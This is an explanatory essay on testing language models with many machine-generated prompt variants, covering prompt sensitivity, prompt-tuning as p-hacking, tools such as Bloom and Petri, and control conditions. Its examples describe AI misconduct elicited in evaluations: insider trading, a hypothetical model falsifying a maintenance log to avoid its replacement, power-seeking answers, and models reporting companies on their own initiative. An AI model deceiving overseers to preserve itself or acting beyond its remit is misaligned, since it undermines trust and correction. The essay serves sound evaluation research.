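# Testing language models with many machine-written prompt variants instead of a few hand-picked prompts

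## Why a few hand-picked prompts are weak evidence, and what is proposed instead

Researchers usually test how a language model behaves by describing a situation in a prompt, the text given to the model, and reading its response. These tests are called behavioural evaluations, and they can examine, for example, whether a model flatters its users, lies under pressure or helps with a crime. Many published claims about a model's honesty or safety are based on a handful of prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, and critics often reply that the prompts were contrived. One proposed remedy is to have a language model write many prompts that all test the same claim, and to draw the conclusion from the whole set.

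### From a prompt to a behaviour rate

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model will trade shares on inside information. The researcher writes a prompt that gives the model the information, the opportunity and some pressure to make money. Because a language model's output is partly random, the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an illegal trade the next, so the researcher sends it many times. Each response is called a run. A judge decides whether each run shows the behaviour. The judge may be a person or a simple rule, but is now often a second language model with written instructions. The behaviour rate is the share of runs that show the behaviour, so 30 illegal trades in 100 runs make a rate of 30%.

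Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes Bloom, an evaluation tool that reports nearly the same quantity under the name "elicitation rate". Bloom's judge scores each run, and the rate is the proportion of runs whose score passes a threshold. A behaviour rate therefore depends on the judge and the threshold as well as on the model.

It is also only an estimate, and researchers use a few statistical terms to describe its uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that, if the study were repeated many times, would produce ranges containing the true value about 95% of the time. The null hypothesis is that the feature under study makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the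 p-value is below 0.05.

If a model trades in 30 of 100 runs of the same prompt, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 21% to 40%. That interval applies only to repeated runs of that prompt, so it doesn't show what the model would do if someone described the same situation in other words.

### Prompt sensitivity

Rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour a good deal. When the change comes from differences in wording or format that should not matter, it is called prompt sensitivity. Researchers first measured it on tests of ability, where every question has a right answer.

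In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording of prompts fixed and varied only the layout, including the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation after them, the spacing, and whether answer options had letters or Roman numerals. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten plausible formats at random and measured the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest difference they reported was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models and models with additional training in following instructions were also sensitive to layout.

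More worrying for anyone who relies on a single prompt, the format can change which model scores higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points under one format, the other model won by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, each on 1,000 test questions. Two teams could therefore have published opposite, statistically significant findings without either making an arithmetic mistake, because the significance tests accounted for chance in the choice of questions but not for the choice of format.

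In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues varied the wording of prompts rather than their layout. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions of standard test tasks, checked the paraphrases by hand, and kept on average 240 per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. Across 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances, both the scores and the ranking of the models changed with the paraphrase. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another that meant the same. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" cut the average performance of one model by 28% and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%, so neither word was better for every model. The paper recommends multi-prompt evaluation, which means testing with many instructions and choosing a summary, such as the average or the best case, that suits the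 purpose.

Some newer models are less sensitive to paraphrase, but other small changes to a prompt can still lower their scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points on average, and GPT-5's by 5.66 with its reasoning set to a minimum. Typing errors and odd spacing lowered the two models' scores by 6.49 and 9.32 points respectively. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a 30-point swing from changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt.

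### How much of it is a scoring artefact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring rather than from the models themselves. Older test software looks for an answer in one exact form, or compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. If a new template leads the model to phrase a correct answer differently, the software marks it wrong, and the model appears to have lost an ability when only its phrasing has changed.

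To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks under 12 templates and scored the answers both conventionally and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under conventional scoring. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 under conventional scoring but 0.005 with the judge. The judge also made model rankings more consistent, raising the average correlation between rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92 among four open models. Mathematics provides a check, because the conventional scorer there already recognised equivalent expressions, and its results varied about as little across templates as the judge's.

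This objection weakens the early evidence. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching on part of their material, and Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by how they ranked the options, a type of method that Hua and colleagues distrust. The 76 points probably do not all reflect lost ability.

Stable benchmark averages are weaker support for using a few hand-picked prompts, because results on individual questions can still change with the wording. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it was the same for only 52%, so for nearly half of them at least one template changed whether the model got the answer right. A technical report from Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania,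 similarly found that changes such as more polite phrasing altered individual responses but had minimal effect overall. Such changes can cancel out over a benchmark's hundreds or thousands of questions, but they have little chance to do so when a claim about deception rests on three prompts.

There is less evidence from behavioural evaluations. In *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, the Aithos Foundation made 200 variants of an insider-trading prompt published by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues: 50 much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It ran each variant 100 times on each model. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. A Llama 3 model made it in more than 85% of runs on the original prompt and about 1% on shorter ones. Qwen 3 made it in 0% of runs on much shorter variants and around 30% on slightly shorter ones.

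The foundation's explanation is that the published prompt got into the training data and now triggers the behaviour by itself. That may be right, but the post leaves the cause open. The scenario elicits the behaviour through pressure, so a much shorter version may also have less effect because it applies less pressure. Variants of about the original length also raised the rates of these two models, which fits either explanation. In either case, a researcher who used only one prompt would have concluded that the Llama model habitually trades on inside information or that it is safe, depending on whether the prompt was the original or a short version.

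### How ten wordings become one

Researchers do not pick their prompts blindly, which makes this kind of sensitivity more harmful. Their choices can mislead even when they act in good faith.

Suppose an author suspects that a model will falsify a maintenance log if an honest entry would lead to its replacement. The first prompt produces one falsified log in 20 runs. The author notices apparent confusion in the responses about who would see the log, and rewrites the prompt to make that clear. The author then removes a confusing deadline from the next version and rewords another that sounds too much like a test. By the tenth wording, the scenario reads well and the model falsifies the log in 9 of 20 runs. The author publishes that prompt with a behaviour rate of 45% and a confidence interval of about 23% to 68%.

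The author stopped revising the prompt when the result appeared, so the result partly determined which prompt was used. Nothing in the paper is false, and each revision had a decent reason. But if the ten wordings together produced 23 falsified logs in 200 runs, the rate over everything the author tried would be 11.5%, well outside the published interval.

Chance alone can produce part of this effect. If the model falsifies the log in 10% of runs whatever the wording, and each of ten wordings is run 20 times, there is about a three in four chance that at least one wording will show a rate of 20% or more. Rerunning the chosen prompt would expose that error. But it would not help if the tenth wording really does bring out the behaviour more than the other nine, because the 45% would then be accurate for that prompt but a poor guide to how the model usually behaves in the situation the prompt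 describes.

*Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) describes the same temptation in machine-learning research to adjust something and try again when the supposedly final results disappoint. The essay says that this leaks information from the test into the system's design, which may be harmless in small amounts, and that prompts offer far more room for it than the numerical settings of older systems did. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, connect it with p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired p-value. A researcher can do this by tuning the prompt, the sampling settings or the output format.

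Critics who call a prompt contrived may have other complaints, such as an unrealistic scenario, but the invented author would find the suspicion of tuned wording hardest to answer. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) call the underlying mistake the fixed-effect fallacy, which means treating a result for the particular items in a study as if it held for the whole population of items they came from. They tested GPT-4 on simple tasks such as counting and multiplication, with enough trials per condition to detect real differences between phrasings. Running one prompt more times makes the estimate for that prompt more precise, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for other prompts.

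### The proposal

The proposed remedy is to sample many prompt variants, written by a generator, which is a language model other than the one under test. The researcher compares results from variants that contain the feature of interest with results from variants that contain an irrelevant feature instead, reports the size of the difference over the whole set, and tests whether chance could explain it. Each part of this method has its own history and addresses a different doubt.

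Having a generator write the variants is meant to remove the suspicion that the author found one lucky wording. For the maintenance log, the author would give the generator the base prompt (the scenario from which variants are made), ask for, say, 100 versions, and run them all. Mizrahi and colleagues had already used a language model to write variants of test instructions, and Bloom goes further by generating different scenarios instead of using fixed prompts. The author still writes the generator's instructions and could tweak them, but no longer chooses individual sentences after seeing what each one does.

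A high behaviour rate over 100 variants would not show what caused the behaviour. The model might falsify logs whenever a prompt contains an extra sentence about consequences of any sort. Testing this requires a comparison. The variants that mention replacement form the target condition. The irrelevant alternatives instead contain a sentence that should have no bearing on honesty, such as a remark that the log will move to a different archive. Results over many such alternatives form a reference distribution, which shows how much the behaviour rate varies when nothing important has changed. Plain paraphrases of the base prompt could serve as the alternatives, though it isn't obvious that they would be enough. If the target condition falls well within the reference distribution, the threat of replacement does not explain the behaviour.

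Readers may also doubt whether the published figure is typical or merely the most striking one available, and whether a real difference is large enough to matter. An effect size calculated across every variant addresses both doubts. If the model falsifies the log in 12% of runs under the threat and in 10% under the alternatives, the effect is two percentage points, even if the best variant produced a vivid transcript. An average can still hide large differences between variants. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the whole distribution of scores across 100 or more prompt templates. It takes the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. The same percentiles can be calculated for behaviour rates, where safety researchers may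 be most interested in the upper tail.

There is also a reason to pool results over prompts even if no one has cheated. According to *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), Brucks and Toubia (2025) hold that no prompt is neutral, so the bias of any one prompt should be offset by aggregating over several. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for estimating how many resampled prompts an evaluation needs for its results to be meaningful.

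The significance test addresses the remaining doubt, that the difference arose by chance. For the log, the null hypothesis would be that mentioning replacement changes the behaviour rate no more than mentioning an archive does. A small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis. But the test has to account for chance in the choice of variants as well as in the runs. Otherwise it will have the same problem that Sclar and colleagues found, where a thousand questions under a single format gave significant results in both directions.

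## How a language model writes the variants, and what population they represent

A significance test can account for chance in the choice of variants only if the researcher can say what population the variants were drawn from. When a language model writes them, that population depends on the model's instructions and on which variants the researcher discards, so the procedure for producing them has to be clear before the statistics can mean much.

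### From a claim to a fixed set

The first step is to state a claim that the results could contradict. For the maintenance log, a usable claim is that the tested model falsifies an entry more often when an honest entry would lead to the model's replacement than when it would not. "The model is deceptive" is too vague to turn into instructions for a generator.

The researcher next lists the conditions every variant must meet. In the log scenario, the model must know about a fault, write the log entry itself, and not have been told to lie. A variant that fails any of these conditions tests a different claim. The workplace, equipment, names and length can vary.

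The researcher also has to decide how far the variants should depart from the base prompt.

| Level of variation | What changes in the log prompt | What a stable result would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Spacing, capitals, punctuation, labels | An accident of layout |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the same sentences | A lucky phrase |
| Tone | A curt supervisor becomes a friendly one | Dependence on one manner of address |
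| Whole scenario | The factory becomes a hospital or a ferry | A quirk of one story |

Varying whole scenarios supports a broader conclusion than varying punctuation, but gives the generator more chances to change something that should stay fixed.

*PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) automates the first two levels for benchmark questions. Its open-source program divides a prompt into four parts: the instruction, the format (labels such as "Q:" and "A:"), the demonstrations (worked examples) and the question. Fixed rules alter spacing, capitals and punctuation or introduce typing errors. A language model uses the prompting method of Mizrahi and colleagues to paraphrase the instruction, or adds related text to the question without changing the answer. The program can also change the choice, number and order of the demonstrations.

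A user loads a dataset, writes a template that marks the parts of the prompt, chooses which changes to apply to each part, and sets the number of versions. In the paper's example, three paraphrases of the instruction and three formats give nine prompts for every question. Five versions of each of four parts would give 625 combinations, so the program can draw combinations at random.

Keeping the parts of a prompt separate lets researchers measure the effect of each one. When Habba and colleagues changed one part at a time, editing the demonstrations changed Llama-3.3-70B's scores greatly on GPQA Diamond but hardly at all on the other tasks. Changing the format had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini's scores on GPQA Diamond but a larger effect on a reading-comprehension test. Researchers who varied only one part could easily have concluded that either model was stable. When several parts varied,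 GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond ranged from 20% to 50%, but each figure is based on only 50 questions, so chance changes in individual answers may account for much of that range.

The same approach works for a behavioural prompt, whose parts might be the model's role, the background documents, the sentence about replacement and the request to fill in the log. The generator needs a different starting point, often called a seed, for each variant, because the same request sent 100 times tends to produce much the same story. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a post from a 2024 training programme for AI safety researchers, lists 15 seeds, such as a request for a long and complex set-up, a particular historical period or a respondent in a specific profession. The generating program picks one at random for each batch and asks for 40 questions at once, which the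 post found reduces duplicates. For the log, a short script could combine 20 workplaces with five kinds of fault and give the generator each of the 100 combinations once. The script would then determine how often each setting appears, regardless of which settings the generator tends to produce.

After the generator finishes, the researcher removes near-duplicates and checks that the remaining variants still have the intended meaning. The researcher must set the rules for discarding variants before running any of them on the tested model. Dropping a variant because it "didn't work" after reading the responses is again choosing prompts by their results, on a larger scale.

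The researcher then freezes the set and publishes it with the generating prompt, the name and version of the generator, its settings, and the rejected variants. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, ask users to cite the configuration file along with their results. The file is necessary but not sufficient, because their tool can write different scenarios each time it runs from the same file. Publication also has a drawback if the Aithos Foundation is right that published prompts get into training data and distort later results. A machine-written set has an advantage here because another researcher can generate a fresh one from the same instructions.

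### How alignment researchers already generate tests

Researchers were using language models to write safety tests well before the current tools existed. The best-known early collection comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022). One of its datasets contains 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, including the desire for power and the willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. People wrote about a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked. The tested model answers with a single letter, so the questions measure what it says about itself more than what it does.

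The dataset has human-written and machine-written questions on the same topics, which allows a rare direct comparison. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* reports that Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the machine-written ones. Averaged over the categories, the gap was 23 percentage points for that model and 14 for GPT-3.5. The 88% figure needs some caution because the post also reports that the power-seeking category's whole answer key was inverted, and an uncorrected key would turn 12% into 88%.

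The post's researchers then had a newer model regenerate the questions, but the average gap fell to two or three points only after they extracted the main topics of the human-written questions and asked the model to write about those. Some of the original gap therefore probably arose because the two sets covered power in different settings. A language model grading quality gave the human-written questions 7.2 out of 10 on average, against 8.1 for the machine-written ones, so the human-written set was not an obvious standard to aim for.

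Newer tools generate whole interactions. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a short description of a scenario and what to probe. A language model called the auditor then plays the user, invents the tools and documents the scenario needs, and talks to the tested model over many turns. A judge scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user. The first release included 111 seed instructions. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at turning one seed instruction into similar variants. This supports having a person write the base prompt for the maintenance log and leaving the variation to the generator.

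Bloom automates more of the work. Its first stage takes a description of a behaviour and produces an account of what the behaviour involves and how it might appear. The second stage writes the scenarios, the third runs them with the tested model, and the fourth judges the transcripts. A diversity setting controls what share of the scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a suite of 50 contains ten distinct scenarios, each with four altered copies.

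Gupta and colleagues checked whether Bloom's generated scenarios detect behaviours known to be present. They used hidden instructions to give models ten odd traits, such as flattery or attributing moral worth to objects, and ran 50 scenarios per trait on each altered model and on its unaltered counterpart. Bloom separated the two for every trait except self-promotion, which the unaltered model already showed at a similar rate. The team also compared its preferred judge, Claude Opus 4.1, with human scores on 40 transcripts and found a rank correlation of 0.86, though it had refined the judge's instructions partly in response to that model's mistakes. These checks are useful evidence that Bloom measures the intended behaviour, but they don't establish how common the behaviour is outside the test. Gupta and colleagues say there is usually no true rate to compare with.

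Human review is another check. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) used scenarios from Bloom, Petri and its own researchers, and people reviewed every machine-written scenario before it entered the set. Then 100 annotators rated the scenarios for realism, with five ratings per scenario, and the average for "scenario fit" was 4.17 out of 5.

Making a scenario more realistic can also change what it measures. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seed instructions, revised the old ones, and added a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor to rewrite. Several tested models then took less drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among more mundane material. The prominence of the opportunity therefore belongs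 on the list of things to hold fixed, though a researcher focused on making the text sound natural might overlook it.

### What the set is a sample of

A set of machine-written variants is a sample of what a particular generator writes when given a particular instruction, after filtering. A confidence interval calculated from the set applies to that population. Readers usually care about a different population, such as the messages users send or the situations an AI agent encounters in use.

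Benchmarks have the same problem. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that a plain average over test questions treats them as a random sample from some real use, which they generally are not. They examined four benchmarks, with eight to 14 models on each. To see whether questions overlapped in what they tested, they shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among the questions, keeping its total score the same, and compared the shuffled results with the real ones. In the real data, models tended to get certain groups of questions right or wrong together more than chance would explain. A benchmark with many questions from one such group gives that group unintended extra weight.

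They then drew 100,000 random sets of weights for the questions. On three of the benchmarks, a model's score could change by up to 10%, and on one of these the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws. On the fourth, a news-summarization task, scores moved by at most 3% and the models' order almost never changed. Random weights do not correspond to any actual use, so the results indicate how easily a ranking could change.

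A behaviour rate depends on the mix in the same way. Suppose the tested model falsifies the log in 20% of runs set in factories and 5% of runs set in hospitals. If 70 of 100 variants are set in factories and the rest in hospitals, the overall rate is 15.5%. If the proportions are reversed, the rate falls to 9.5%, although the model hasn't changed.

The mix of variants can depend considerably on which model writes them. Gupta and colleagues had four models write political questions from the same definition of political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than the others did, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. The results also depend on which model plays out the scenarios. A model instructed to become ever more cheerful scored only about one point higher than its normal version on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 played out the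 scenarios, but about six points higher when the other models did.

Machine-written questions can differ greatly from the ones real users ask. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares the two for a question-answering system that looks up documents before it replies. The machine-written questions were detailed and spread over the whole document collection, whereas people typed short queries, often a single phrase, that concentrated on a few pages. A trivial system that always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real queries and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. Nearly half of the real queries needed live information or a refusal, while the synthetic questions always had an answer because they were written from existing documents.

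Behavioural tests select scenarios in a similar way, usually on purpose. Bloom's scenarios are meant to elicit the behaviour, while most situations at work offer no occasion for it. A rate of 12% over generated scenarios therefore can't be used to estimate how many real maintenance logs a model would falsify. Anthropic makes the same point about Petri's scores. Their absolute values depend on the proportion of seed instructions that could plausibly bring out each behaviour, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". It recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

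The wording also differs from real use. Anthropic compared messages written by Petri's auditor with a large collection of human chats. The auditor used "curious" 233 times as often as the humans did and "genuine" 183 times as often, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message, despite instructions to write in lower case with uneven spelling. Tested models may recognise such text as artificial, and even if they don't, it poorly represents how people write.

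Researchers who have real material can measure the gap or reduce it. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups the behaviours of real and simulated users into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each test from the transcript of an actual coding session, because auditors that build an environment from nothing can produce contrived and inconsistent ones. An add-on described in Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model has in actual use. These methods bring the sample closer to one kind of deployment, but they are less help with claims about situations that have not happened yet, because no records of them exist.

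### Why more variants do not remove a shared bias

A large enough set of variants will average out only those peculiarities of the generator that differ from one variant to the next.

Let θ be the average behaviour rate over the situations that the claim is about, and let b be the amount by which the generator's style raises or lowers the rate on average. Each variant i also has its own deviation, u_i, and these deviations average zero over everything the generator might write. If there are enough runs per variant to ignore sampling noise, the average over n variants is

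θ + b + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n)/n.

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero. The bias b does not depend on n at all.

Suppose the correct rate is 10%, the generator's dramatic style raises the average to 16%, and true rates vary between variants with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 25 independent variants, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample average and the average for the generator's population) is 20/√25, or four points. A typical 95% interval would be about 8% to 24%, which includes the correct rate. With 400 variants, the standard error is one point and the interval is about 14% to 18%. The larger study estimates the average for the generator's population more precisely, but its interval excludes the correct rate.

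A comparison between conditions can remove some of this bias. If the dramatic style adds six points to the rates in both the target condition and the irrelevant alternatives, subtracting one rate from the other removes the effect. That is a good reason to trust a difference more than an absolute rate. The cancellation fails if the style affects the two conditions unequally, or if it pushes both rates so close to zero or 100% that no difference can appear.

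If three unrelated models write variants from the same instruction and the results agree, the peculiarities of any one model are less likely to explain them. Habits that all three models share could still affect the results, and there is some evidence that such habits are common.

### Repetition

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models repeat themselves and resemble one another when they answer open-ended questions. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper describes the results as two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds the effect across 23 models and 13 languages, with machine answers clustered more tightly than human ones. Prompting the generator in another language is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

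Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and many other comparisons appeared less often, so it was wrong to describe the responses as two clusters. But they do not dispute that the responses were concentrated, and the concentration is what matters for anyone generating variants.

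Their measure of it is useful for prompt sets too. If p is the share of the set that belongs to each idea, the effective number of ideas is

exp(−Σ p ln p),

where the sum runs over all the ideas. Ten equally common ideas give ten. If 400 of 500 log variants concern aircraft, 50 concern hospital equipment and 50 concern lifts, the effective number of settings is about 1.9. For the metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues found 6.2 over all the responses, and only 1.9 when they kept the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor instead of a menu.

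Researchers usually check for repetition with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar numbers. They remove one of any two variants whose similarity exceeds a threshold and sort the rest into clusters. Similarity is scored on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8, because answers to the same prompt share so much vocabulary and form. Variants of one base prompt may share even more, so it would be safer to have a person mark some pairs as the same idea or different ideas and to use those labels to set the threshold.

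The number of clusters is not very dependable either, because it varies with the clustering method. On the same metaphor data, one method found between 22 and 41 clusters per topic, another between 6 and 17, and a third between 4 and 23. Readers often judge diversity by eye from two-dimensional plots, but the plots of this data retained only 25% to 41% of the variation. Clusters are good for finding groups of near-copies. For the published diversity figure, it is probably better to label each variant by its setting, fault and source of pressure, and report the effective number of each.

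If measured diversity is low, the remedy is to change the instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased measured diversity. *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026) gives less support for relying on prompting alone. In models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, reducing average similarity from about 0.85 to 0.65 required both assigned personas and a modified sampling method. Both results suggest that a researcher should not expect much variety from simply asking for it.

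### Drift in meaning

Paraphrases can also differ too much from the original. Habba and colleagues had two annotators check 100 machine-written paraphrases of test instructions and found that 96% kept the original meaning. One that didn't replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone", which is more ambiguous. Another kind of failure was leaving out an opening statement that the model was an expert. With only 100 paraphrases checked, the true failure rate could be from about 2% to 10%.

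Behavioural prompts leave more room for such errors because they are longer and depend on more details. "An honest entry will lead to your replacement" might become "the system may be upgraded", which weakens the threat. A paraphrase of the background might omit the only mention of the fault, so that a false entry would be an innocent mistake. Errors that affect both conditions tend to hide a real difference between them, while errors that occur mainly in one can create a difference unrelated to the claim.

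Human reviewers check the variants without knowing the hypothesis or any results. They receive the variants in random order and answer a question about each fixed element: whether the model knows about the fault, whether anyone has told it to lie, and what will happen if it is honest. Specific questions work better than asking whether two long texts mean the same thing, because a reviewer can easily overlook a missing sentence. Two people should independently review at least part of the set so that the researcher can report how often they agree.

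A language model can do a first screening, but it should not be the only reviewer. A model gave the machine-written questions an average score of 8.1 out of 10, even though they included questions with no text, duplicates that appeared ten or more times, and stray code. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* proposes a more demanding test, in which the researcher instructs a model to give the best possible answer and then the worst. If it cannot produce both, the question may be unclear or mislabelled. For the log, the researcher could instruct a model to falsify the entry in every variant. If the model tries and the judge still sees no falsification, the variant cannot measure the behaviour, so an honest result on it is weak evidence of honesty.

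### A generator that knows the hypothesis

Telling the generator what the researchers hope to find is the error most likely to produce a false positive. Anthropic advises Petri's users to name the behaviour under test, because this helps the auditor probe effectively, but warns that the auditor may then push the tested model towards that behaviour unrealistically. In early tests of whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, the auditor's messages sometimes included a question about whether any authorities should know, so those tests measured whether the model would respond to a hint. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a grading rubric that lowers an auditor's score for such hints.

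Sometimes the leak is much cruder. In the older multiple-choice dataset, some answer options ended with a note explaining that the choice indicated a desire for power, and others ended with "PICK THIS". The researchers who found these endings thought the generator was probably reproducing something from its training data. A simple text search would catch most of them.

A generator that knows the hypothesis can also bias a comparison between conditions in a less obvious way. It may write one condition, the threat of replacement, as a tense scene with a named manager and a deadline, and the other, a move to a different archive, as one dull sentence. The tested model might then respond to the drama rather than the threat. Anthropic found some evidence that such cues matter when it added lines like "The FDA cannot find out about this" to scenarios about corporate wrongdoing. The lines had a measurable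 effect on how often Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported the company, but not on how often the other models did. Models also sometimes reported a company for secretly dumping water, even though the documents described the water as clean and safe.

The best protection is to make both conditions from the same templates. The generator writes each log scenario once, leaving a gap for the consequence of an honest entry, and its instructions don't include what will fill the gap. A script then inserts the sentence about replacement to make the target variant and the sentence about the archive to make the control. A hundred templates produce 200 prompts in matched pairs. The prompts in each pair are identical outside the gap, so a vivid template is equally vivid in both conditions.

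If a study needs separately written scenarios, a researcher can check for leakage by deleting the critical sentence from every variant and training a simple classifier to predict the condition from the remaining text. Accuracy well above chance on variants it was not trained on means the conditions differ in some other way. The 2024 audit used a similar classifier on its power-seeking questions and separated the human-written from the machine-written ones with 99% accuracy, even though people reading a random question had trouble telling which kind it was.

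With a template, the rest of the scenario can't refer to the consequence, which rules out a story in which colleagues discuss the coming replacement. The tool also has to allow exact control. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's ordinary mode cannot guarantee that only one word changes between two cases, although users can instruct it to use fixed prompts in single-exchange tests. Finally, a template equalises only the text around the gap, so the sentence about the archive could still be shorter, duller or less relevant to the task than the sentence about replacement, and any of those differences could affect the result.

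## Choosing the irrelevant alternatives

The sentence about the archive is supposed to match the sentence about replacement in every way except that it contains no threat. A perfect match is impossible, so researchers have to decide which similarities matter, and their choice can change the result.

Some studies don't include an irrelevant alternative. In the maintenance log example, the researchers would add the threat to the prompt and report that the behaviour rate rose from 10% to 16%, even though almost any added sentence might have raised it as much.

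In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues put short, unrelated stories in front of moral dilemmas. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral, or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). With one model, Llama-3.2-3B, all three kinds lowered the probability of choosing the action that followed a moral rule. A researcher who had tried only the foul smell could have reported that disgust makes the model behave worse.

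In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) explain the difficulty with a concept from causal inference. Every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes both the feature of interest and the words that express it. For instance, a researcher can change a patient's gender by replacing "he" with "she" throughout or by changing one line from "gender: male" to "gender: female". The two edits may affect the output differently. "The effect of gender" therefore has a single value only if every way of expressing the change has the same effect, which is rarely a safe assumption with language models.

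Statisticians have three ways of handling this. They can define the treatment so narrowly that only one version remains, test many versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average over the versions. Yang and colleagues take the last approach, then check whether the average effect exceeds what harmless editing would produce.

### Four comparisons

Researchers can measure harmless variation in at least four ways, and each one excludes a different explanation.

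| Comparison | Example for the log prompt | What a larger effect of the threat rules out | What could still explain the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The same prompt again | Randomness in the responses | Any change of wording |
| Paraphrases | The same scenario reworded, with no threat | General sensitivity to wording | The presence of new content |
| One fixed irrelevant sentence | The log will move to a different archive | The mere presence of an extra sentence | Some oddity of the archive sentence |
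| A family of irrelevant insertions | Fifty sentences about archives, car parks, canteen menus and so on | The usual effects of adding new content | Anything that the threat has and the whole family lacks |

Repeated runs are the weakest comparison, but they are necessary because an effect smaller than the model's own randomness is no effect for practical purposes. Paraphrases are easy to produce for any prompt, and for some claims they are enough. If the researcher only changes the value of a feature already in the text, such as "he" to "she", a paraphrase that changes a similar number of words is a reasonable match. Paraphrases match an inserted threat less well because they add no new information.

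A fixed sentence adds information, but it also has effects of its own. Suppose that 50 irrelevant sentences produce true behaviour rates between 4% and 16%, and the threat produces 12%. A researcher who compares the threat with the sentence at 4% will report that it raises the rate by eight percentage points, while one who uses the sentence at 16% will report that it lowers the rate by four. Running all 50 sentences gives the reference distribution and shows that 12% is well within the range that irrelevant sentences produce.

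### What survives a comparison with paraphrases

Yang and colleagues first tested the problem on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept 919 diagnostic questions in which the patient's gender was clinically irrelevant, swapped the gender, and recorded the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changed. The flip rate was 14.9% for an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On its own, that rate seems to show that the model diagnoses men and women differently.

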